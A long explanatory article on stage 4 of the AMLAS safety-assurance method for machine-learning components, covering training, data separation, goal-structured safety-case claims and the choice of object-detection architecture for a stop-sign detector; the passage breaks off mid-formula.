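# Assuring the model learning stage of machine-learning development

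## What a safety case needs to know about training

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for arguing that a component built with machine learning is safe enough to work inside a larger system, such as a car or a satellite. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal paper by the same six researchers, follows one example from beginning to end, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. In the fourth stage, which covers training, developers have to justify the type of model they chose, their training settings, how they carried out the work and the model's results on their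 own test data.

### Learning from labelled examples

Nobody can program a stop-sign detector by hand, because nobody can list the patterns of pixels that a stop sign makes in rain, at dusk or behind a branch. Developers instead collect images, have people label them, and run an algorithm that finds a rule to fit the labels. This is supervised learning. Its raw material is a training set of *n* pairs,

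T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ),

in which each x is an input and each y is its label. For a camera, x is a long list of pixel values, about 6.2 million of them for one high-definition colour frame, which is why developers usually shrink or crop the frames first. Paterson and colleagues assume that some unknown function f produced the labels. The aim is to find a function h that comes close to f.

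Most modern models contain a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as θ. Training searches for values of θ that make the loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or imprecise answer on a single example. The algorithm computes the loss, shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Developers set other quantities, called hyperparameters, before or during training. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each shift.

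The loss compares h with f only at the labelled examples. On the road, the model must generalise, meaning perform well on images outside the training set. A program that stored the training set and looked up the answers would have zero loss but be useless at an unfamiliar junction. Overfitting is a more common and less obvious version of the same fault. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that separates safe scenes from hazardous ones, using real images with sensor noise and simulated images with artefacts. An overfitted model draws an intricate boundary between the two classes that follows the noise, so it does badly on new scenes. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence of safety.

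### Safety cases and their notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, so a case for a detector on British roads does not carry over to German ones. British law did much to establish the practice. According to NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set safety as a goal without prescribing how to reach it, because earlier legislation had struggled to keep up with new technology. People then needed a way to show why an activity was safe, which led to safety cases. Engineers in rail, aerospace, defence and nuclear power now write them too.

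AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws an argument as boxes and arrows. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it. Six elements are enough to read a training argument. A goal is a claim, for example that the detector meets its safety requirements. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, for example by taking the requirements one at a time. A solution, at the bottom of the diagram, points to a piece of evidence such as a test report. Context states the conditions under which a claim holds, such as the roads, the camera and the version of the model. A justification gives the reason for accepting a step, and an assumption is a statement that the writers deliberately leave unsupported. For each stage, Hawkins and colleagues provide a pattern, a diagram with blanks in curly brackets that developers fill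 in with the details of their own component.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that a poorly made diagram can make an argument look more rigorous than it is, and that reviewers find it harder to spot what is missing from an argument than to check what is there.

### The six stages and the place of the fourth

In stage 1 engineers work out which of the whole system's safety requirements the machine-learning component must meet. In stage 2 they translate these into ML safety requirements, which are measurable conditions on the model, such as a minimum detection rate. Stage 3 produces the data. Developers train the model in stage 4, and people sufficiently independent of them verify it in stage 5. In stage 6 the team puts the model on its real hardware, tests it there and plans how to monitor it in service. The order is not strict, since a failure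 in verification may send the team back to collect more images or rewrite a requirement.

The objectives of Stage 4 are to train a model that meets the ML safety requirements, to test how well it meets them on data not used to build it, and to write an argument that is open about trade-offs, assumptions and uncertainties. The developers start with the ML safety requirements (artefact H in the AMLAS documents), the development data (N), the internal test data (O) and the blank argument pattern (W). They finish with the model (V), the internal test results (X), a model development log recording their main decisions (U) and the completed learning argument (Y). The 2021 guidance is the better source for these letters, because the journal article's diagram of this stage labels the safety requirements N.

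Activities 10 to 12 of AMLAS cover model learning. In activity 10, the team creates candidate models, usually many, by varying the hyperparameters. In activity 11, it tests each candidate on the internal test data and selects one. If none meets the requirements, the team goes back to the data or even to the requirements. In activity 12, it fills in the argument pattern with claims about the kind of model, its parameters, the development process and the test results.

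In the safety case, the claim that the model meets its ML safety requirements rests on the verification in stage 5. The learning argument is a supporting argument, attached to that claim at what GSN calls an assurance claim point, a small black square marking where a separate argument must show why a step or item, in this case the model, can be trusted. Hawkins and colleagues briefly justify this extra argument by saying that assurance of the development process matters for machine learning as it does for traditional software.

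### Three data sets, and who may see them

Because a model can fit its training set and still fail on the road, AMLAS keeps three separate collections of data.

The team builds the model with development data, which it may examine as much as it likes. This data includes the training set and the validation set. Machine-learning practitioners use the validation set to compare settings while they work. Safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking that requirements or data are fit for their purpose, and the two meanings cause confusion when the two groups work together. The development team also holds the internal test data, but may use it only to test candidate models. If the team lets this data influence how it builds a model, that is data leakage, and the test no longer measures performance on unseen inputs.

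Developers do not see the verification data, and the model is tested on it only after they have declared the model fit for release. If they knew which image a model failed on, they could add it to the training set and obtain a model that gets that image right, without learning anything about the class of failures it came from. Hawkins and colleagues add that the degree of independence between development and verification should match how critical the component is, so a highly critical one may need separate teams or organisations as well as separate files.

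Developers want their data balanced across classes and complete across operating conditions, while verifiers try to break the model and over-represent hard but realistic cases. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

### The stop-sign detector

The detector works on frames from a video camera. It draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, for example as "car" or "stop sign". Other software combines these results over time and decides whether to brake. Paterson and colleagues describe what a team would do with such a detector but report no measured scores, so the numbers below illustrate how to state a requirement.

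| Label | Condition | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Correct detection and location of any stop sign on the planned path, in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres | The car enters a junction without stopping |
| SR2 | Under 1% probability, in each frame, of detecting a stop sign on the route where there is none | The car brakes for nothing and another hits it from behind |
| SR3 | Position of the sign correct to within 1.2 metres | The car obeys a sign meant for other traffic |
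| MLR1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs | Covers SR1 to SR3 in one metric |
| MLR2 | MLR1 holds across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign | Performance drops in bad conditions |

The SR rows are stage 1 requirements, which apply to the component whatever technology engineers use to build it. Developers train the model to meet the MLR rows, which are the stage 2 translation of these requirements. The 95% is a rate per frame, derived from how many stop signs a careful and competent driver misses per 1,000 miles, how many signs the car will pass, and how many frames the decision software needs. The 80 metres depends on the car's top speed and its braking in bad weather.

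A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, during which a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 170 frames. SR1 allows the detector to miss the sign in eight or nine of them. SR2 would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the decision software never brakes because of a single frame. Both figures are much less reassuring if errors cluster, as they probably do, because mud on a sign would affect all 170 frames. If a team pooled the frames from every sign, a detector that missed one sign in twenty in every frame could still pass SR1. The words "any stop sign" favour the stricter reading, in which the 95% applies to each sign, and a safety case should state this explicitly.

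Mean average precision (mAP) depends on how closely predicted boxes match the true ones. Detection software measures this by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 40 pixels square, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels, share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold. Precision is the fraction of predictions that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real signs that the detector finds. Each prediction has a confidence score. When developers lower the score needed to report a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with 1 as the best possible value, and mAP is its mean over the classes of object. If stop signs are the only class, mAP equals the average precision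 for stop signs.

As written, MLR1, the mAP requirement, does not secure the three requirements it replaces. Paterson and colleagues give it no IoU threshold, and the same detector can score well at a threshold of 0.5 and badly at 0.75. The value of 0.90 is also too low for SR1. A detector that finds the sign in 92% of frames and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.92, so it satisfies MLR1 but falls short of the 95% in SR1. Paterson and colleagues do write that a single value can rarely serve as a safety threshold, and they ask developers to show that the chosen one secures all three requirements. But the check they sketch for SR3 tests the wrong implication. It would show that a box bad enough to violate MLR1 also violates the distance requirement, whereas safety depends on every breach of the distance requirement also being a breach of MLR1. A team that borrows the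 example should still test SR1 to SR3 separately.

### What AMLAS covers

AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers train on a fixed collection of labelled data before the system goes into service. It covers only the machine-learning component and takes the system's safety requirements as given. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, lists published applications to satellite detection of wildfires, emergency braking for pedestrians and the treatment of sepsis. The sepsis system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions rather than from labels, so people have already used AMLAS beyond its main purpose. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes adapting all six AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning.

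The journal article is mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, and a footnote places large language models outside that focus. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) argues that the complex development of general-purpose AI can exceed the limits of established assurance methods, which depend on a specific context of use. Habli is also one of the six researchers behind AMLAS.

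Within that scope, there is still a dispute about whether an account of a model's training can show that the model is safe, or only that its developers were careful. Most of what stage 4 produces is process evidence, which describes how people made the model. Product evidence describes how the finished model behaves and comes from tests and proofs. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), whose survey was the starting point for AMLAS, hold that assurance can come only from understanding the process by which people produce and use a component. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its general ranking of arguments by merit, puts proof and repeatable measurement at the top, followed by statistical analysis and then independent review. It puts "process followed" in the last group, with staff competence.

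## The claims to be made about training, and what supports them

The learning argument, the part of the safety case about training, contains six claims. The top claim, G4.1, is that the development of the model is sufficient. Two claims support it, G4.2 about the model's results on the internal test data and G4.3 about how the team developed the model. G4.3 depends on three more claims, about the type of model, its parameters and the development process.

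| Label | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the model is sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results (X) |
| G4.3 | The development approach is sufficient | G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 |
| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate for meeting the requirements | Model development log (U) |
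| G4.6 | The model parameters are appropriate for meeting the requirements | Model development log (U) |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate for meeting the requirements | Model development log (U) |

AMLAS has no G4.4, so a writer who notices the gap has not lost a claim.

"Sufficient" in G4.1 is qualified by the strategy beneath it, which is to argue that development was sufficient within the constraints of the target deployment. A context box lists constraints such as performance, cost and resources. For the stop-sign detector, the tightest constraint is probably the computer in the car, which may have to process 30 frames a second. To keep up, a team might choose a smaller, faster network and lose some accuracy. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers make decisions for reasons other than safety, but want them to show that these decisions do not compromise the safety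 requirements. The pattern has no claim for this, however, and without one "sufficient" can come to mean the best the team could do on the hardware. A team that makes such a trade-off should add the claim under G4.3.

The evidence for G4.2 is a document recording how the selected model performed on the internal test data. In a justification box (J4.1) beside the claim, the writer has to explain why those results indicate that the model meets its requirements. This is the hard part, because G4.2 covers only one collection of images. Whether 95% on those images indicates that the model meets SR1, the detection requirement, depends on how many different signs they show and in what weather. GSN does not attach evidence to justifications, so a writer who has figures on the signs and weather should turn J4.1 into a claim and put the figures under it.

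In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues explain what the remaining claims cover. G4.5 covers the choice of model type, such as a decision tree or a neural network. G4.6 covers tuning. G4.7 covers the decisions a team makes as it trains successive models, including the choice of architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers) and software tools. The type of model and its architecture therefore come under different claims.

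The word "parameters" in G4.6 is also misleading. A modern detector has millions of parameters in the usual sense, and nobody can justify each one. The 2021 text refers to parameters that the team has "appropriately tuned" and describes activity 10 as tuning hyperparameters, so hyperparameters are the sensible reading. The journal article refers to "the parameters obtained", which sounds like the learnt values. Writing "hyperparameters" in the claim would avoid the problem.

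Some training decisions have no claim of their own. *Implementing requirements using ML*, York guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, includes among the engineer's tasks constructing a loss function, deciding how much training data to hold back for validation, and reusing models from related contexts. These decisions can affect safety. If the loss penalises a missed stop sign no more than a missed parking sign, training may improve detection of parking signs at the expense of stop signs. A team can put such decisions under G4.7 if it does so explicitly.

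G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 all cite the model development log, so G4.3 has only one item of evidence behind it, although the diagram numbers the three references separately, as Sn4.2 to Sn4.4. The people whose decisions are in question wrote that log. If they filled it in from memory a week before the review, all three claims would lose their support. This is a realistic worry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and treating safety cases as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice.

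### Where the argument attaches

In the stage 2 pattern, G2.2 is the claim that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements. Below it, the argument divides into performance requirements (G2.4) and robustness requirements (G2.5), then takes each requirement separately and leads to the stage 5 verification argument. G2.2 also has two context boxes, one for the model and one for the data, each with its own assurance claim point. The learning argument attaches to the model's claim point, outside the path to verification, and the data argument attaches to the data's. Rejecting the learning argument would therefore leave every link from hazard to verification intact, which limits how much that argument can add.

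The idea comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), in which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complained that engineers were putting anything that might bear on safety into a single argument. This mixed direct arguments about hazards with general reassurance and made weak points hard for reviewers to find. The paper proposed two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust each inference, piece of context and item of evidence in the safety argument. Claim points mark where the two connect.

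For a piece of context, the confidence argument has to show that it is appropriate and that it is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws. Engineers often judge trustworthiness by how an item was produced, which is how an account of training comes to be included in a safety case. The 2011 example is an insulin pump whose safety argument refers to the pump's design documents. It raises modest questions about whether the word processor corrupted the document, whether the case cites the right version, and whether a patient has altered the pump. For the stop-sign detector, the equivalent question is whether the model named in the context box is the one the team tested. None of the six claims covers this, although a mix-up between versions would undermine every result.

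AMLAS also leaves out part of the 2011 structure, in which a confidence argument first gives grounds for believing a claim. The argument then identifies the gaps in what the team knows, called assurance deficits, and shows that the remaining gaps are tolerable, either because evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist or because the rest of the case depends little on the claim. The learning pattern contains only the grounds. The objectives of stage 4 call for an explanation of uncertainties, but the pattern has no claim for it, so the explanation may end up deep in the log or be missing.

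When Hawkins and colleagues introduce the attached argument in the 2021 guidance, they justify it only with the comparison already mentioned, that assurance of the process matters "as for more traditional software". The comparison is weaker support than it appears. The same six researchers open the 2025 article by arguing that established methods for assuring traditional software do not apply to machine learning, because its development is so different. If they are right, process evidence may not support claims about machine learning as it supports claims about traditional software. The article's description of G2.2 omits the comparison and gives no other reason for the attached argument.

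### Working from the 2021 and 2025 versions

The six claims differ between the two versions only in a "the" that the 2025 journal article adds to G4.2. The 2021 guidance marks required elements with the word "shall" and briefly explains each claim. The 2025 article reduces this to a paragraph and applies the stage to the stop-sign detector. Someone writing a learning argument needs the 2021 text for what the claims mean and the 2025 text for an example. Both contain small mistakes that are easy to copy into a safety case.

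| Version | Place | Printed | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Activity 11; notes on G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 | Activity 5 | Activity 10 |
| 2021 | Activity 11, internal test data | H | O |
| 2021 | Activity 11, selected model | M | V |
| 2021 | Note on G2.2, pattern W | ML Data Argument Pattern | ML Learning Argument Pattern |
| Both | Stage 4 diagram, item N | Safety requirements | Development data |
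| 2025 | Data argument diagram | G2.2 and G2.3 | G3.2 and G3.3 |

The last of these could cause confusion, because it leaves the 2025 article with two claims labelled G2.2, one about the model and one about data requirements. The learning argument attaches beside the claim about the model. For the artefact letters, the lists of inputs and outputs at the start of each stage in the 2021 guidance are safer to use than either diagram.

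### What would make "appropriate" false

G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 all depend on the word "appropriate". Evidence can do little to support a claim if nobody can describe a finding that would refute it.

G4.5, the claim that the type of model is appropriate, can usefully be read to mean that the team has looked for features of this type that would stop it meeting a requirement on the road, and has found none that the team cannot deal with. If G4.5 meant only that some model of the type can meet the requirements, it would add nothing to G4.2, because a selected model that passes the internal test already shows as much as the test can show about its type. If it meant that the type is the best available, no team could establish it without trying every type.

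Such a feature can be simple. Suppose that a stop sign is 75 centimetres across and that the camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view. At 80 metres, the distance in SR1, the frame covers about 92 metres of scenery and the sign is about 16 pixels wide. If the chosen detector shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across, the sign is only about 5 pixels wide. The team can test whether the detector recognises signs that small, and if it does not, G4.5 is false. G4.2 might still hold, because the failure would have little effect on the results from an internal test set with few distant signs.

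G4.6 would be false if the team had tuned the hyperparameters for the wrong target, such as average precision over all road signs when the requirement concerns stop signs. It would be doubtful if a second run with the same settings and a different random start produced a model that failed. Paterson and colleagues point out that every candidate model is different because chance plays a part in training. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the settings are good.

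Data leakage is the obvious refutation of G4.7. An untested mixture of training techniques is another, and Paterson and colleagues call it essential for a team that combines techniques in a new way to show that they still work together. Leakage is more troublesome because it may not show up in the log. If near-identical frames from one journey end up in both the development data and the internal test data without the team knowing, the log will look orderly even though the process was flawed.

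In the 2011 paper, Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking, for any gap, how likely it is that the missing analysis would count against the claim. In their example, software must always return a value, but nobody has checked it for infinite loops. For the detector, a team that has trained only one type of model should ask how likely it is that a comparison with another type would have favoured the other type. The team cannot judge this from a log that records only the reasons for its choice.

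### Two claims in nearly the same words

G4.2 is the claim that the selected model satisfies the requirements "when using the internal test data". G5.3, in the 2025 verification pattern, is the claim that a requirement is satisfied "when using the test data", which a context box identifies as the verification data. The wording is similar enough that a reader could mistake the two for the same claim.

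The developers use the internal test results to choose among their candidate models, so the chosen model's score tends to overstate its performance. They do not see the verification data, and a separate claim, G5.2, states that verification was independent of development. G4.2 is supported only by the internal test results and J4.1, whereas G5.3 is supported by the verification results and by claims that the test platform represents the one in service (G5.6) and that the data is sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in its operating context (G5.9).

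A reviewer can check the distinction by looking at the artefacts. G4.2 should cite internal test results (X) on internal test data (O), and G5.3 should cite verification results (Z) on verification data (P). If the same file appears under both, the case no longer has an independent check.

The verification pattern also takes the requirements one at a time, while G4.2 covers them all in a single sentence. It would be better to divide G4.2 the same way. For the stop-sign detector, MLR1 (mean average precision) and MLR2 (the same score in rain, fog and other bad conditions) would become separate claims, so a comfortable pass in daylight could not obscure a narrow one in fog.

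G4.2 is product evidence because it concerns what the model does. The learning argument therefore covers more than how carefully the developers worked, which is all that G4.3 covers.

### From properties to decisions

York's work on arguments about training began before AMLAS. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) set out the properties that developers should aim for at each stage. The properties for model learning were that the model should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) turned these lists into an argument pattern. It left out reusability as less relevant to safety and kept the other three model properties.

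Their pattern already used six assurance claim points, one on each of five items of context and one on the verification evidence. At each point the writer had to show that the team's activities ensured the desired properties. In the example for model learning, the claim that the model is performant rests on claims about the training process, the hyperparameters, the choice of metrics and the measured results. The robustness claims are that adding altered images to the training data helped, and that the team has identified real-world situations in which the model is not robust. For interpretability, the team has to show that it specified the right requirements and that the model meets them.

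Claims of this kind can be specific enough for a test to refute them. In one of the paper's examples, the requirement that small scratches on a camera lens should not greatly affect classification becomes a requirement for an accuracy of at least 0.98 with a scratch of up to 1 millimetre. As evidence, the team added synthetic scratches to the training images, then tested the model on images taken through lenses that it had scratched in the laboratory.

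The 2021 guidance replaced this with claims about the decisions developers take, so a team can gather the evidence as it works. Performance and robustness became types of safety requirement in the main argument, where independent verification supports them, so the learning argument no longer has to make the same case. Interpretability now appears in the main argument only if it matters to the safety of the system. The newer wording is also more defensible, because Picardi and colleagues wrote that the training process "ensures" the required performance, which no training process can do.

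The newer pattern also has drawbacks. It replaced measurable claims, such as the one about scratches, with judgements of appropriateness supported only by the log. It also made the effect of a decision harder to see, because the older pattern had a claim linking the altered training images directly to robustness. Hawkins and colleagues require the log to state how key decisions affect performance or robustness, so the information may survive, but a reviewer has to find it there, and the team does not have to defend it as a claim.

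The more serious loss is the claim that the team has identified situations in which the model is not robust, which the learning pattern does not replace. In the 2025 paper on safety cases, Hawkins wants safety cases to be used to look for ways a system may be unsafe, and developers had to do that to support the older claim, while they could still change the model. A team can restore the claim by adding one under G4.3 that it has found the conditions in which the selected detector performs worst, such as partly hidden signs at dusk, and citing the measurements as evidence. G4.3 would then have some support that did not come from the log.

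## Choosing the type of model and its architecture

Under G4.5, a team has to show only that the type of model is appropriate. When choosing the model, however, developers are expected under the 2021 guidance from Hawkins and colleagues to find the form "most effective at satisfying the ML safety requirements", though they may decide using expert knowledge and past experience. Experience can show that a model is a sensible candidate, but not that no other would do better. Precedent, interpretability, hardware limits or a direct comparison of alternatives can support the more modest claim in G4.5.

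Few people would argue for using a decision tree as the stop-sign detector. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, which works when each input means something by itself, such as a patient's age. A single pixel means nothing on its own, but a neural network can learn its own features from many pixels.

The remaining choice is which object-detection network to use. One-stage detectors such as YOLO (You Only Look Once) predict boxes and labels in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region. DETR and its successors use a transformer, a network in which any part of the image can affect how the network interprets any other part. All of these detectors contain a backbone, the large part of the network that turns pixels into features. AMLAS covers model type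 under G4.5 and architecture under G4.7, but the same evidence is relevant to both, so a team can write one justification and cite it twice.

### Precedent

Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO because developers have already used it for perception in autonomous driving, citing one conference paper from 2021. That is a fair reason to put YOLO on a shortlist, but it gives little support to G4.5. YOLO is a family of detectors that dates from 2016, and its versions differ considerably in size and accuracy, so a precedent for one is weak evidence for another. Researchers can also show that a detector works on road images without measuring how often it misses a sign at 80 metres, so a published paper is no substitute for a service record.

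A team that cites YOLO's successes as precedent should also cite *YOLO-LLTS* (2025), which describes a YOLO-type detector built for traffic signs in low light. On night images from a German benchmark, the detector had a recall of 62.4%, 3.2 points ahead of the next best detector, so it missed more than a third of the signs. SR1, the detection requirement, allows misses in 5% of frames, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the benchmark may include signs more than 80 metres away.

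An argument from precedent fails if the earlier use differed in a way that affects safety, such as the size of the stop signs in the image or the consequences of missing one. The best such argument would be based on the same release of the same model and include how many stop signs it encountered in service and how many it missed.

### Interpretability

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that decision trees may suit many medical prognosis problems better than neural networks. Trees have given excellent results in prognosis, and when the data has few variables, clinicians can follow the basis for a decision. This can make a system safer if a clinician has time to check the reasons and overrule decisions based on bad ones.

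Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that interpretable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. She also argued that an explanation added later to an opaque model cannot be fully faithful, because a perfectly faithful one would amount to the model itself. For images, she favoured networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

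In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that careful testing of accuracy matters more than explanation, because doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. Hoffmann and colleagues raised a more technical objection in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). They found that ordinary compression artefacts could lead networks that compare images with stored examples to make matches that made no sense to a person. An architecture that looks interpretable may therefore mislead the people who rely on it.

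People in a moving car won't read explanations at 30 frames a second, so London's position fits the stop-sign detector better. Interpretability can still help the engineers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports road tests of a traffic-sign system in which one network finds signs and another classifies them. On unlit rural roads the detector's mAP fell to 56.6% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the classifier remained competitive on the signs the detector found. The developers could tell that most of the trouble lay in detection, which would have been harder with a single network doing both jobs.

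A team can test whether interpretability helps by showing engineers the model's explanations and asking them to predict its errors on new images. If they predict no better than engineers who saw only the images, interpretability does not support G4.5.

### Hardware limits

A detector that cannot keep up with the camera is unsafe, however accurate it is. Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, timed four detectors on a Jetson Nano, a small, cheap computer for embedded devices. The fastest, YOLOv8n, ran at about 26 frames a second, and the transformer-based RT-DETR ran at about 8. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in about six seconds, during which RT-DETR would process 47 of the camera's 170 frames.

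The system in *Beyond Benchmarks* ran at 31.6 frames a second in dense city traffic and 42.3 on dark rural roads. Its classifier runs once for each sign found, so the system is faster when there are few signs, and also when the detector misses them. A team should therefore report the frame rate in its busiest scenes.

Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that developers build in one software library and convert to a lighter library for the vehicle. The conversion stores the weights with less precision, which may reduce accuracy. Developers should compare architectures after conversion, because one may lose more accuracy than another.

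Hardware limits can rule out some models but can't show that the remaining ones are good enough. A hardware justification for the choice is false if a rejected model meets the deadline, or the chosen one misses it, when run on the real device alongside the rest of the car's software. The limit also depends partly on budget. If no model that fits the computer meets SR1, the team needs a better computer.

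### Comparing architectures under changed conditions

The most useful basis for choosing a model is a direct comparison, because it measures what the models do. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from an American driving dataset and tested, without further training, on Swiss images of fog, rain, snow and night. Each detector made 100 passes through the training data at the same learning rate. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

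| Detector | Clear | Mean of four bad conditions | Night | Share of clear score kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 73% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 75% |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 80% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 69% |

Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score in bad weather, but YOLO11m scored higher both in clear weather and on average in bad weather. A safety requirement sets an absolute level of performance, so YOLO11m is the better candidate on these numbers. The share of the score kept is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a detector that performs badly in all conditions can still keep a large share of its score.

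The ranking also depends on which error matters most. At night Faster R-CNN missed fewer cars than YOLO11m, finding 69% of them against 60%. But only 18% of its car detections were correct, against 69% for YOLO11m, so it would do badly on SR2, the limit on false detections. Part of the difference may come from where the researchers set the confidence threshold. Faster R-CNN's confidence scores were also much less reliable than those of the YOLO models. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of detections that were correct was at most 0.02 for the YOLO models, 0.20 to 0.28 for Faster R-CNN and above 0.43 for DETR. Decision software that brakes only on confident detections would have to allow for this.

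The study provides only limited evidence. Mahin and colleagues trained each model from a single random start, so small differences may be due to chance. Moving from American to Swiss roads changed the streets and the camera as well as the weather, and they did not test on clear Swiss images to separate these effects. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, yet those two classes make up half of the night score. DETR's result in clear weather is so poor that the shared training settings probably did not suit it. The classes also did not include traffic signs.

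Eje and colleagues removed the change of location by darkening the test images. They trained on clean pictures of potholes and speed bumps and measured the same kind of score.

| Detector | Clean | Simulated night | Severe darkness | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.883 | 0.612 | 0.324 | 8.2 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.894 | 0.570 | 0.305 | 18.5 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.881 | 0.590 | 0.268 | 25.8 |
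| Faster R-CNN | 0.779 | 0.548 | 0.215 | 4.4 |

Here the transformer was the most robust detector in severe darkness and Faster R-CNN the least, almost the reverse of the Swiss test's ranking by share of score kept. The two results do not contradict each other, because RT-DETR is a much later design than DETR, but they show that a label such as "transformer" is a poor guide to robustness. In simulated heavy rain, all four detectors kept only 24% to 31% of their clean scores.

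Simulating low light can introduce errors of its own. YOLOv8n scored only 0.056 at dusk with an earlier method of darkening images, which the researchers attributed to unrealistic artefacts, and 0.855 with their final method. They also tested a network that brightens images before detection. Using it on every image lowered scores at dusk by 16% to 31%. At simulated night, it raised RT-DETR's score to 0.679 but lowered Faster R-CNN's to 0.442. A car's image processing may also adjust light levels, so the comparison of models has to include it.

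A detector's backbone may matter more than its family for robustness to degraded images. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) studied six families of detector that find objects named in a text prompt, using ordinary photographs degraded by pixelation, turbulence and motion blur. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their scores on clean images, even when the rest of their designs differed, with three exceptions among 23. Under pixelation, the best transformer-based model kept 88% of its score, while the YOLO-type models kept 14% to 27%.

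Stop signs were among the easiest classes to detect in pixelated images. However, robustness also rose with object size, and pixelation affected objects no larger than 32 by 32 pixels more than large ones. With the camera described earlier, a stop sign is about 16 pixels wide at 80 metres and reaches 32 only at about 40 metres. The result may therefore be a poor guide to performance between 80 and 40 metres, where the car most needs an early detection.

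A team's own comparison would not support G4.5 if retraining from new random initialisations reversed the ranking, if the preferred model had been tuned more than the alternatives, or if the metric was not the one in the safety requirement. Published comparisons can help the team decide which conditions to test and which architectures to include.

### A weak and a strong justification

A weak entry in the model development log might read:

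> We chose YOLO because it is a fast, modern detector that is widely used in autonomous driving.

Every word could be true of a detector that misses half of all stop signs at dusk. A strong entry, with made-up figures, might read:

> We compared YOLO11m, YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN, each converted for the car's computer. Each had the same development data, 40 tuning runs and five final runs from different random starts. We tested them on validation journeys that supplied no training images. Each percentage here is the share of frames with a correct detection within 80 metres, for the worst sign and worst run in each condition. At dusk YOLO11m reached 96% and YOLOv8n 90%. Faster R-CNN reached 97% but ran at 11 frames a second, and we need 30. All three met SR2 and SR3. YOLO11m's weakest condition was fog, at 92%. Most misses were signs under 20 pixels wide, so we increased the input resolution.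 This raised the fog result to 95.3%, and the model ran at 31 frames a second in our busiest scenes. We will reconsider the choice of YOLO11m if the computer changes or if the result for any condition falls below 95%.

In the strong entry, the team uses precedent only to choose the shortlist. The entry records a weakness in the chosen model, what the team did about it, and which finding would overturn the decision. The team compares the models on validation data, so the internal test data remains unused until the team has its candidate models.

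### Whether the smallest adequate model is the safest

Hawkins and colleagues give an example of a log entry in which the team adds a penalty for the number of neurons to the loss, "to ensure that the simplest model possible to meet the safety requirements was selected". Adding such a penalty is a form of regularisation. In symbols, training would minimise

L(θ) + λN(θ),

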